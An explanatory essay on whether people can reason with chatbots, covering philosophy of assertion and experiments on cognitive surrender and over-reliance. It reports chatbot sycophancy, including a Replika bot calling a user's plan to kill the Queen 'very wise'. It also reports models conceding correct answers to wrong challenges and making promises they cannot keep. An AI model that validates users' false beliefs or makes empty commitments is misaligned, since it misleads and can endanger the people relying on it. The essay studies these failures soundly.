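Osler (2025) argues in *Hallucinating with AI* that a false belief can start with the user and grow in conversation with a chatbot, whereas the usual concern is that the chatbot states something untrue and the user believes it. Suppose a tenant wrongly believes that their landlord wants them out, and asks a chatbot how to respond. The chatbot might explain tenants' rights, suggest keeping a record of incidents and draft a firm letter. This could all be sound advice if the landlord were hostile. But the tenant ends up with a file of evidence and a plan, which make the belief seem much better supported than before.

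Osler draws on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can be spread across a person and the tools or people they rely on. In a well-known example from the philosophers Clark and Chalmers, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the address of a museum in a notebook. They argue that the notebook is part of his memory. Osler imagines an Otto who uses a chatbot instead, and the chatbot introduces an error by including a made-up museum in a list of his favourite places.

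A chatbot can build on the user's own errors because it works both as a notebook and as something like a companion. Osler starts by observing that people check their sense of reality against other people's, as when someone asks a partner whether they can hear a ringing noise too. A chatbot seems enough like a person that its replies feel like confirmation, even to users who know it is a machine. But it usually starts from the user's account, so its apparent confirmation may rest only on what the user told it.

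Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. Chail believed he was an assassin from the world of *Star Wars*. In the preceding weeks he had discussed his plan with a Replika companion chatbot, which called the plan "very wise" and assured him he was well trained. Osler suggests that this approval may have made the delusion feel shared, and so helped lead him to act on it.

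A single case cannot establish this, and Osler calls the suggestion speculative. Chail had psychosis and might have acted without the chatbot. Current assistants also don't simply approve of what users say. Even the ordinary chatbots in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment raised some points against the choices users were leaning toward. But those users were asking about decisions, and a chatbot that gives reasons against a plan may still accept a false account of the facts behind it.

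Osler's argument doesn't depend on accepting that a notebook or a chatbot can be part of someone's mind. Osler also identifies a problem that the usual measures of over-reliance would not detect, because the chatbot in the landlord example may never give a wrong answer. Osler expects the problem to persist even if chatbots become more accurate and less sycophantic, since they have few ways to check what users say about their own lives. The chatbot could still ask what the landlord had actually done and whether anything else might explain it.

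## Whether a chatbot can reason together with a person

When two friends work out which lease one of them should sign, they are trying to answer the same question, and each changes course when the other makes a good point. They can hold each other to what they said earlier, and both want the person signing to choose the right lease. This example suggests four conditions for reasoning together: a shared question, responsiveness to the other's reasons, standing by or withdrawing what one has said, and caring whether the other gets it right.

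Comparing a chatbot with other sources of reasons makes it easier to judge whether it meets these conditions. Suppose the tenant can also consult a handbook on renting, a tutor on a housing course who reads from a script, and an opponent in a practice debate who has to argue for the one-year lease.

| | Shared question | Responds to the tenant's reasons | Stands by or withdraws claims | Cares whether the tenant gets it right |
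|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook | No, it covers renting in general | No | Only the publisher can, in a new edition | The author may have cared about readers in general |
| Scripted tutor | Yes, if the script covers it | Only where the script allows for them | Can disown the script but not change it | Perhaps, but this can't affect the words |
| Debating opponent | Yes | Yes, closely | Yes, while people are listening | No, the aim is to win |
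| Chatbot | Follows the question as it changes | Often, but may give way to bad reasons too | Revises claims when challenged, which may not be enough | Disputed |

The debating opponent meets every condition except caring, yet few people would say that the two sides of a debate are reasoning together. Caring therefore seems to be part of what people mean by the term. Reasons can still be useful without it, since the tenant may learn more from the opponent than from a kind tutor with a poor script.

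A chatbot is better than the handbook or the tutor at following a question and responding to reasons. If the tenant mentions a job application in another city, the next reply will usually take it into account. But models tend to agree with their users, and a partner who gives way to every objection is not responding to reasons. Philosophers mainly dispute whether a chatbot can care about getting things right for someone and whether anyone can hold it to what it says.

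### Grice and cooperative speech

Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, compared conversation to other activities that people do together for a shared purpose. His cooperative principle is that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Its four maxims are that speakers should be informative, say only what they have good grounds for, be relevant and be clear.

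Listeners use the principle to infer more than a speaker says. Suppose a tenant asks a friend, "Could I get out after a year?" and the friend replies, "There's a break clause." The tenant infers that the answer is yes, because a cooperative friend wouldn't bring up a clause that didn't apply. The tenant may also infer that leaving is cheap, because a cooperative friend would have mentioned a fee of 2,300. People can draw the same inferences from a chatbot's reply, but inferring anything from what it leaves out is risky unless something makes the chatbot mention what matters.

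Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, uses Grice's principle to argue that present models cannot make assertions. Almotahari counts a statement as an assertion only if the speaker is giving their word as part of a joint inquiry, in a way meant to pass on knowledge.

The argument turns on an attitude that Almotahari calls discursive respect. Speakers have it if they are disposed to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation, and to speak accordingly. The definition adapts the philosopher Stephen Darwall's account of respect as giving something its due weight in deciding what to do. (A boxer respects an opponent's left hook in this sense.) The argument has six steps:

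1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So present-day language models are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Anyone who makes an assertion must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. Therefore present-day language models cannot make assertions.

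The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Step 1 is nearly true by definition, because Grice's maxims already require speakers to get things right for their listeners. Step 4 assumes that the best examples of a thing reveal its nature, just as chemists use pure samples to study gold. Liars fit the account because they exploit the same ability by pretending to do their part.

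Almotahari supports step 2, that models are incapable of discursive respect, by asking what users owe them. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, someone who receives respect and gives none back is free riding. So if a chatbot had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it some in return. But while a person who walks away from a friend in the middle of the friend's sentence owes them an explanation or an apology, a person who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is replying owes it nothing. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot never had discursive respect for the user, and suggests that users owe it none because disrespect can't harm a present-day model by making it feel small, as it can a person.

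### Objections to the argument

Some users feel that they ought to be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to video game players who dislike hurting virtual animals. These players know the animals aren't real, but the pretence affects their feelings anyway. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that users owe chatbots nothing, so it isn't evidence for that claim.

It is less clear that a helpful disposition must create a debt. Suppose a system works out what the tenant needs to know, checks its facts, and mentions the break fee without being asked, but has no feelings. The tenant would owe it nothing, yet it would give the help that makes a cooperative friend worth asking. Almotahari considers a version of this objection, in which a model has "quasi-respect" that plays the same role as respect, and replies that anything playing that role would also create the obligation to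 return it. But that obligation seems to depend on whether one can treat the partner unfairly, which has little to do with conveying facts. Step 2 is therefore the weakest part of the argument.

In a keynote talk, Schlangen (2025) set out a similar argument in both directions. If assertion requires personhood and models are not persons, then models don't assert. But someone convinced that models do assert could use the same first premise to conclude that models are persons. Most people would sooner give up the premise that assertion requires personhood, which suggests that it needs more support than it usually gets.

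Almotahari also argues, more directly, that models lack discursive respect because their training objective is to continue text plausibly, whatever the facts. That is the objective in pretraining, but developers now also reward models for answers that a program has checked. Correctness therefore does shape what these models write, at least where an answer key exists, although they may not care about the tenant.

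Another objection is that small children seem to make assertions before they can speak cooperatively in Grice's sense. Almotahari replies that these are assertions only in the everyday sense of the word. Adults manage a conversation with a small child rather than relying on the child to do an equal share, and they learn from the child in a different way.

Another objection is that an accurate chatbot can pass on knowledge whether or not it respects anyone. Almotahari gives a similar reply, agreeing that it can but comparing this to the way macaques inform one another by reliable signals. The conclusion that a chatbot cannot give the tenant its word is therefore less troubling than it first appears, because the tenant may still be able to learn the cost of a lease from it.

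### The airport loudspeaker

In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) question whether assertion depends on the speaker's state of mind. They compare an airport employee announcing a gate over a loudspeaker with a computer making the same announcement, and ask why only the employee's announcement would count as an assertion. They argue that the message has the same function in both cases, that passengers gain knowledge from it for the same reason, and that hearing it is the same experience.

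Freiman and Miller call the computer's announcement quasi-testimony. A machine's words count as quasi-testimony if its designers built it to produce them in a way that sufficiently resembles human testimony, and if the words conform to standards like those that apply to people in the same setting. They list differences between quasi-testimony and human testimony, including that human testimony comes from someone with moral worth.

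Almotahari replies that passengers gain knowledge from the employee and the computer for different reasons, because the employee is cooperating with them and the computer is not. Almotahari adds that this assumes the employee isn't performing the task robotically.

That exception is a large concession, because many announcements are routine and passengers can't tell an attentive announcer from a bored one. They believe both announcers because the airport keeps its gate information accurate. Freiman and Miller quote a similar point from the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who holds that the announcement only has to relay something known, even if the speaker doesn't know it.

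People sometimes pass on knowledge this way too. In another of Freiman and Miller's examples, a constable on patrol wonders how his wife is. A paperboy passes the question along a chain of neighbours and returns with the answer, "She's fine, Constable." If the constable objects that she was ill that morning, the paperboy can fairly say he is only repeating what he heard. He is responsible for relaying the message accurately, but not for its content.

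A chatbot's lease recommendation differs from the gate announcement and the paperboy's message because there may be nobody behind it who knows the answer. Someone at the airport has assigned the gate, but nobody at the chatbot's developer has worked out whether this tenant should sign for two years. The loudspeaker comparison therefore works best when the chatbot repeats something people have already established, such as a legal notice period. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, argues more generally that how to interpret a text depends on the process that produced it, even if another process would have produced the same words.

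### Being held to what one has said

The American philosopher Robert Brandom describes language as a game of giving and asking for reasons. On this account, asserting something means taking on a commitment. Someone who says that the two-year lease is cheaper is also committed to what follows, including that the one-year lease costs more. If someone challenges the claim, they are obliged to give a reason for it. If they can't, they lose their entitlement to the claim and should withdraw it. People keep track of each other's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

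Producing the right words is not enough to make or understand a claim. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old says the house is on fire but doesn't try to leave, which shows that the child doesn't grasp what the claim involves. In another, a parrot reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. People can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as they could from the reading on a measuring instrument, but the parrot hasn't made a claim.

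*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) applies this account to AI. Speakers are responsible for what they assert, and most philosophers agree that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible, so machines cannot assert anything. According to Sparrow and Flenady, a machine's output becomes a reason for belief only when a person vouches for it and so takes on the commitment. If nobody is in a position to vouch for it, they say there is a testimony gap.

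Sparrow and Flenady's comparison between AI and a parrot understates what models can do. They acknowledge that ChatGPT can sometimes report that a red thing is coloured and cannot also be green, but object that it can't stop at a red light or take responsibility for failing to. Assistants can now act on some of their conclusions, for example by booking a flight they have recommended. They still can't take responsibility, which Brandom's account requires.

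A chatbot that revises its claims under challenge may seem to meet Brandom's standard. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tested this in a single exchange with Claude Sonnet in November 2025. Muhammad asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model opposed a ban and favoured regulation, partly because such companions can offer "genuine comfort". Muhammad then asked it to reconsider the question in harsher terms, such as "commodification of intimacy". It called for stronger regulation but still opposed a ban, pointing out that society regulates social media and dating apps rather than banning them.

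Finally, Muhammad stipulated that, in long-term studies, AI companions had increased social withdrawal and worsened mental health. The model agreed that this conflicted with its earlier claim about comfort and said that a ban would become more defensible. But it kept to phrases such as "if the data showed" and never said that the claim had been false. Muhammad concludes that the model described what revising its view would involve but did not fully revise it.

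This is weak evidence that the model failed, because the studies were invented for the test. A careful person in the same position might also say what would follow if the findings were real, without withdrawing anything. Muhammad concedes that the test is narrow and that people often forget what they said or are unclear about having changed their minds.

Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, reports a simpler check on two models from that year. After each model multiplied two large numbers, Piwek challenged the result. Google's Gemini always conceded, even when the challenge was clearly wrong, while GPT-4o offered to recompute. Piwek thinks neither behaved like a speaker who cares how others assess what they say. Better models might pass both tests by withdrawing false claims and standing by true ones, which would make them much more useful to argue with.

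Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, holds that even this would not be enough. In Fenoglio's view, being committed to a claim means occupying a position among people who can challenge and sanction one another, and no behaviour can show that a system occupies that position. More capable models therefore don't change the conclusion.

This means that technical progress would not undermine the argument, but it also shifts the question from how well the chatbot performs in conversation to what place it has in human institutions. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the place it now lacks.

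### When the conversation ends

If a friend gives a tenant bad advice about a lease, the tenant can complain months later, ask for help with any resulting fee, or stop taking the friend's advice. A chatbot may have no record of the conversation the next time the tenant opens the app. If it does, it can produce an apology, but *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that apologising requires more than asserting something. The speaker must also have the right attitude towards their own conduct and the social standing to apologise for it. A chatbot might lack both even if it could hold beliefs about the world.

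Promises are easier to test. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the system can carry out. Suppose the chatbot says, "I'll remind you before the deadline for the break clause," but has no way to send a reminder. Unlike a friend who forgets to send one, the chatbot was unable to keep its promise from the start.

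Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests for follow-up action. When the models had no suitable tool and nothing in the set-up mentioned this, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9 per cent of their responses. For a leading model, the rate was only 4.4 per cent, mostly because it asked questions or put off committing itself. But every model sometimes made a promise without using the tool it needed to keep that promise. Developers can fix much of this by giving models a reminder tool and training them to use it. The tenant would then get the reminder, whether or not the chatbot had undertaken an obligation in Brandom's sense.

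It is also unclear who is responsible when a chatbot says something false. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, points out that speakers owe the truth to particular people. If a friend tells the tenant that the bank is open on Sundays and it isn't, the friend owes the tenant in particular an apology or an excuse. With a chatbot, many philosophers would hold the company behind it responsible instead. Löhr thinks that this doesn't work, because users can only make sense of the conversation by attributing the claims to the chatbot itself. So either chatbots don't really speak, or people need a broader notion of responsibility that could cover them, which is the option Löhr prefers.

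Freiman and Miller credit the philosopher Sanford Goldberg with an objection that also applies to what a company can vouch for. A thermometer's makers can vouch that it is generally reliable, but not that a particular child's temperature is 38.2°C. Similarly, a chatbot's developer could vouch for how often the model is right about rents without having judged any one tenant's case. Someone who relied on a wrong answer could still demand compensation from the company, but nobody there had assured them that the two-year lease was the right choice.

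### Truth, fairness and sincerity

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas set a more demanding standard for conversation. When people talk to understand each other, they implicitly claim that what they say is true, that it is right by norms others could accept, and that they mean it. A friend who tells a tenant, "The contract requires two months' notice, it's only fair to the landlord, and I'm telling you for your own good," makes all three claims openly. The tenant can challenge each one by reading the contract, arguing about fairness, or considering how the friend has behaved. Habermas calls this communicative action, as opposed to strategic action, in which a speaker, such as a debater who only wants to win, uses whatever words will bring about a chosen result.

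Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that chatbots are "linguistic machines" that perform communication but can't fully take part in it. A person's claims rest on living in the physical world, belonging to a society and having an inner life, all of which a chatbot lacks. A chatbot also can't reflect on its own rules and change them. If its developer bans certain words, it has to do without them, whereas a person can contest such a ban.

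Monti's argument is strongest on sincerity. A tenant can compare a friend's words with years of conduct, but a chatbot that says it wants the best for the tenant has no conduct outside the conversation to check this against. The argument is weaker on truth, since a chatbot that can search the web can look up the notice period and correct itself, even though it has never rented a flat. Many human advisers also work under rules they can't change, but they can criticise those rules and resign, while a chatbot that criticises its rules still follows them.

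Monti adds a concern from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who held that people judge their own desires, which he called strong evaluation. The tenant might want the longer lease and ask whether that desire comes from a wish to put down roots or from a fear of change. The answer depends partly on the words available. A chatbot that keeps describing two years in one place as "stability" encourages a different view from one that keeps calling it "being tied down".

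Friends also influence each other in this way, but each friend's view of what matters can change. Monti argues that with a chatbot, only the user reconsiders anything, and the developer may have chosen the vocabulary. If many people learn from a few such systems how to describe what matters to them, whoever controls the systems could gain a form of power over those people. The concern is reasonable, but Monti supports it with philosophical argument and does not measure how much chatbots change the way people describe what they want.

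### The case that a chatbot can reason with someone

On a functional account, a system reasons if it takes in considerations, draws conclusions that they support, detects conflicts and corrects mistakes, regardless of what it is made of or whether anyone can blame it. Some sceptics accept part of this. Piwek, for example, thinks that training and instructions may give models something functionally equivalent to goals, and that it would be too convenient to dismiss them as speakers by saying they have no goals.

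The best evidence that models reason in this sense is that they now prove open mathematical theorems. They can't have found these proofs by repeating them from their training text, because nobody had written them. A proof also doesn't need anyone to take responsibility for it, because each line follows from earlier ones, and a computer program can check this regardless of who wrote it. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that whoever runs the checker takes responsibility for the result. But that person has good reason to accept the theorem because the proof is valid, just as they would if a colleague had written it.

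Suppose a mathematician proposes an intermediate step in a proof, the model finds a counterexample, the mathematician adds a condition, and the model completes the proof. Unlike a model proving a theorem alone, they have reasoned together, because they worked on a shared question and each contribution depended on the one before. It matters very little here whether the model cares if the mathematician gets it right, because the proof checker would expose a mistake.

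The lease is different because no program can check the recommendation, and a reply can be true and look relevant but still leave out the break fee. A friend who wants the tenant to choose well has a motive to think of what the tenant forgot to ask. A chatbot may also raise the fee if its training or instructions make that likely. Under the functional account, the two are equivalent only if the chatbot raises such omissions as dependably as the friend, including when the question is unfamiliar.

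The meaning of a chatbot's words is also in dispute. Almotahari suggests that present models don't understand what it is for a sentence to be true, and compares truth to winning in chess. Someone understands winning only if they know how to use the idea to guide their moves. Similarly, someone understands truth only if they know how to use the idea to guide what they assert for a listener's benefit, which Almotahari thinks models can't do. Almotahari presents this as a doubt that others might answer.

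*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the opposite view, that chatbots' utterances have meanings and can be true or false. It notes that developers who want honest models already assume this, since a model can be honest or dishonest only if what it says can be true or false. The developers could be wrong to assume this. But the tenant can check whether the sentence "The two-year lease saves 1,200" is true, and anyone who denies that the sentence has meaning would have to explain what the tenant is checking.

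People's behaviour provides another argument. The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished informants, who tell us things, from mere sources of information, such as thermometers, which we read. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2026) observes that people generally treat chatbots as informants: they argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive. Petruzella uses this to argue that it is inconsistent to treat chatbots as informants on most subjects but dismiss whatever they say about their own inner states.

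These habits don't establish that chatbots are informants, since people might be mistaken or pretending. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that they are usually pretending, much as a theatregoer can fear for a character without believing the danger is real. On this view, a chatbot's words have meaning only within a game of make-believe, but people can still learn about the world from the game. Mallory compares it to using a pocket calculator. People "ask" the calculator for a sum and can "trust" its answer because its outputs reliably match the correct results. People play a similar game with a Ouija board, but its outputs have no such connection to the facts.

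On balance, the functional account gives good grounds for saying that people can reason with a chatbot, in the sense that its replies can respond to their thinking and advance it. Brandom and Habermas describe a fuller relationship in which each side is accountable to the other, which current chatbots don't provide. Whether to reserve the phrase "reasoning together" for that relationship is partly a choice about words.

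### What trust depends on

If a chatbot is an instrument, the tenant should trust it according to its track record. If it is an informant or a partner, the tenant seems to need good faith from it as well. A knowledgeable friend who wanted the tenant to stay in the neighbourhood might make the longer lease sound better than it is.

Good faith affects calibration only through its effect on how often the answers are right. Suppose an adviser tries to give the right answer on a share s of questions, is right with probability a when trying, and is right with probability b otherwise. Then the overall chance that an answer is right is:

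p = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If a is 90 per cent, b is 50 per cent and s is 75 per cent, p is 80 per cent. The tenant should be 80 per cent confident in such an adviser's answers, and just as confident in an instrument that is right 80 per cent of the time. A track record on similar questions already reflects any bad faith, so the tenant doesn't need to know s.

The formula is useful when circumstances change. If the adviser starts earning a commission on two-year leases and s falls to 50 per cent, p drops to 70 per cent, and the old track record overstates how reliable the adviser now is. The same applies to instruments, because their makers have aims of their own. Freiman and Miller report that car makers design speedometers to show more than the true speed, and that a recorded message such as "your call is third in line" may give whatever number the designers think will keep the caller waiting.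 So a tenant who regards the chatbot as an instrument still has to ask what its operator wants from it, even without having to ask whether the chatbot itself is acting in good faith.

Calibration therefore doesn't require anyone to settle what a chatbot is. Two tenants who disagree completely about this could see the same 100 answers, 80 of them right, and both reasonably expect the next answer of the same kind to have about an 80 per cent chance of being right. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI could be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Sparrow and Flenady allow that a person may be justified in vouching for a machine they can't explain, if they have watched it perform reliably and their peers respect their judgement.

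Beliefs about what a chatbot is can still lead people to miscalibrate their trust when they move to a new subject. An honest friend who is good at arithmetic but knows no tenancy law will admit to not knowing the law, so it is fairly safe to rely on the friend's answers about both. A tenant who thinks of the chatbot as an honest friend may expect the same of it, and take a confident answer about break clauses as a sign that it knows the law. But a chatbot that is accurate about rents may give wrong answers about break clauses just as confidently. The tenant can test this by asking legal questions whose answers a local advice service has published, and noting whether the chatbot gives wrong answers confidently or indicates uncertainty.

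## When accepting an answer without checking is reasonable

Nobody has time to check everything they are told. Whether it is reasonable to accept an answer unchecked depends on the task a person delegates and their grounds for trusting the result. For example, a tenant who has tested a chatbot on a dozen rent calculations and found every one right has some reason to stop checking its multiplication.

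If the tenant asks the chatbot only for the total rent under each lease, then decides alone how to weigh the break fee and the chance of moving, the tenant is delegating a subtask, much like using a calculator for a sum. If the tenant knows little law and accepts the chatbot's answer about the notice period, the tenant is deferring, which means accepting an answer because of its source. Deference is justified if a person has good reason to think the source is more reliable than their own judgement on that kind of question.

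A tenant might also read a chatbot's advice to "Take the two-year lease" and sign without considering whether the chatbot had enough information to recommend this. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this cognitive surrender, meaning that someone adopts an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. An observer can't easily tell surrender from justified deference, because in both cases the person accepts the answer and moves on. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. But someone who defers to such a system without any reason to think it is better has only been lucky.

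### Deferring to an authority

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that deferring to human experts is sometimes more rational than thinking for oneself, because a layperson who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is legitimate for someone who would act better on the reasons that apply to them by following the authority than by weighing those reasons directly. Linda Zagzebski applied a similar test to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argued that a person may adopt another's belief if they conscientiously judge that this is more likely to lead them to the truth than working it out themselves. Both hold that the authority's word should then replace the person's own reasons, not just be added to them.

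Replacing one's own reasons with an assistant's answer is sometimes the most accurate policy. In the earlier example of three people using the same assistant, User B would have done better to accept everything, while User C gained by rejecting some answers. Overriding a source improves accuracy only if the person is right more often than the source in the cases where they override it. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were only slightly better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones, so many users of an accurate model may be more like B than C.

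Jennifer Lackey objects that people who have set aside all their own reasons have no way to notice when an authority says something outrageous. She would treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh alongside other evidence. Raz's account leaves some room for noticing such errors, because he distinguishes clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong without redoing the sum. A total that is out by thousands may show no sign of error. Similarly, a tenant could generally defer to a chatbot on arithmetic and still object if it said that saving 50 a month came to 12,000 over two years.

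On all these accounts, a source can be an authority on one subject and not on another. A chatbot might deserve deference about notice periods but not about whether to sign a lease, because the tenant has private knowledge that the chatbot lacks. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns that a chatbot that seems human also seems to have the abilities that would justify deference, so people may defer to it on matters where it hasn't shown those abilities.

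### Three experiments on cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In Study 1, 121 people solved puzzles alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o on the page if they wished. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale. This second group opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

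People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with the assistant solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, including puzzles for which they never opened the chat. Their confidence averaged 77.0 per cent, compared with 65.3 per cent for people working alone, and was not significantly lower among those who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant.

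The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how often the assistant misled people. Its wrong answers were mistakes people often make on these puzzles anyway, and people working alone were wrong more than half the time. Some of those who "followed" the assistant would have made the same mistake without it, but the researchers did not record first answers, so it is unclear how many. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm.

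Shaw and Nave also classify behaviour by its result. Across all three studies, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2 per cent of the time, which counts as surrender. They overrode it and got the answer right 19.7 per cent of the time, which counts as offloading, the researchers' term for strategic delegation. Classifying by result makes surrender look better established than it is, because it also counts people who thought hard and still found the wrong answer convincing.

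Study 2 tested time pressure on 485 people, giving 228 of them 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent on a puzzle without AI and from 51.9 to 38.9 per cent on the puzzles with it, so on average the assistant hardly reduced the effect of the limit. Accuracy with the assistant depended on whether it was right. Under time pressure, people who used it at least twice solved 71.3 per cent of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong.

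In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the assistant, the share of wrong answers they rejected rose from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent, though they still accepted most of them. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2 against 87.6 per cent), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The researchers introduced the payments and the feedback together, so the study can't show which helped.

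### The break-even point

These results also show how accurate the assistant has to be before people are better off with it. If the assistant is right on a share p of the puzzles and people behave as they did in Study 1, then:

Average accuracy with AI = 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p)

When p = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5), or about 36 per cent, this equals the 45.8 per cent that people managed alone. The same calculation works for Study 3.

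| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

So access to the assistant helped on average in Study 1, even though the assistant was wrong half the time. The formula gives 51.3 per cent, 5.5 points more than people achieved alone. A rough calculation that treats all the answers as independent puts the gain between about 1 and 10 points, and the break-even point between about 26 and 46 per cent.

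Payment and feedback raised the break-even point because people who received them did much better alone, and so needed a better assistant to gain anything. When the assistant was wrong half the time, this group scored 63.3 per cent with it and 64.2 per cent without it. The comparison is approximate because the Study 3 figures without AI come from a single puzzle per person.

The formula assumes people would behave the same way with a better assistant. If they did, an assistant that was right 95 per cent of the time would raise their average only to 69 per cent, because they didn't consult it on nearly half the puzzles. Someone who consulted it every time and accepted every answer would score 95 per cent. With such an assistant, people would lose far more accuracy by not consulting it than by accepting its answers without checking.

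Evidence also suggests that under-reliance deserves attention. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AI. The teams missed 3.9 per cent of opportunities to adopt correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7 per cent of cases where they had started with the right answer. Some strong teams relied on the AI too little and some weak ones too much. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of missed opportunities rose to 64.5 per cent.

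### The objection that researchers plant too many errors

Shaw and Nave needed hidden instructions to make GPT-4o give the tempting answer half the time. Current models seldom make such mistakes unprompted. Kim, Palod, Fregosi, Yazan and their colleagues also made the AI wrong on half of the questions. Nobody warned the participants, many of whom had probably found chatbots mostly right on similar questions. It is reasonable for people to accept an assistant's answers if they expect it to be right 95 per cent of the time and expect to solve fewer than half of the puzzles alone. On this view, the participants' habit of accepting answers was sensible, but it failed in these experiments because the researchers had made the AI wrong unusually often.

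The objection is sound against the claim that these experiments show people do worse with AI than without it, since the break-even calculation suggests the opposite for any assistant of ordinary quality. It is weaker against the over-reliance rate, which counts only cases where the AI is wrong.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, acknowledge that following AI advice is usually rational. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers tried to remove the complication that following advice is usually rational by using advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that was almost always wrong about such details.

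In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. The figures were 44 and 3 per cent in a replication, and 35 and 1 per cent when the advice appeared automatically. Across the experiments that did not pay for accuracy, people were right 27.5 per cent of the time without AI and 9.2 per cent with it, so the advice must have led some people to abandon answers they would have got right. Average confidence, measured in only one experiment, was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

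Three of the experiments also tested paying people 10 cents for each right answer and fining them 10 cents for each wrong one. In the experiment that reminded people of this before every question, those with AI declined 8 per cent of the questions, up from 2 per cent, and answered 16 per cent correctly, up from 11 per cent. They lost about 6 cents per question on average. People without AI under the same rules declined 41 per cent and roughly broke even. Anyone who declined every question would have neither gained nor lost money.

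Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants' shift away from saying "I don't know" can't be sensible delegation, because the tool was unreliable. But whether delegating is sensible depends on what a person has reason to believe, and participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had chosen questions the model would get wrong. A person who gets a good answer from a reliable source should stop saying "I don't know". GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, apart from the hardest one. The experiments are better evidence that people don't notice when a question is outside the range a chatbot can answer. The researchers say nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually right.

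### What over-reliance looks like on screen

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of over-reliance in what people do while they work. They gave 77 people three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt: ranking 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. Participants worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to include errors and defend them if challenged. The material for the summary contained 11 errors, and the material for the trip contained 20. For these two tasks, the researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the errors that remained in a participant's finished work.

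A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers split the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar segments automatically, and looked for groups associated with high or low over-reliance.

| Activity | Higher over-reliance | Lower over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits |
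| Starting the task | No typical pattern | Reads the task closely first |
| Consulting the chatbot's answer | Goes back to it for each item | Reads it, then works independently |
| Editing | Scrolls quickly and pastes long passages | Changes particular words and sentences |
| Having doubts | Pauses, questions the chatbot, then accepts its answer | No typical pattern |

Doubt alone evidently didn't protect one participant, who disagreed with the chatbot's ranking, discussed the reasons with it, and reported that "it convinced me". The chatbot had been instructed not to back down, so this may happen less often with an ordinary chatbot, but it illustrates the risk of checking an answer by asking the source that gave it.

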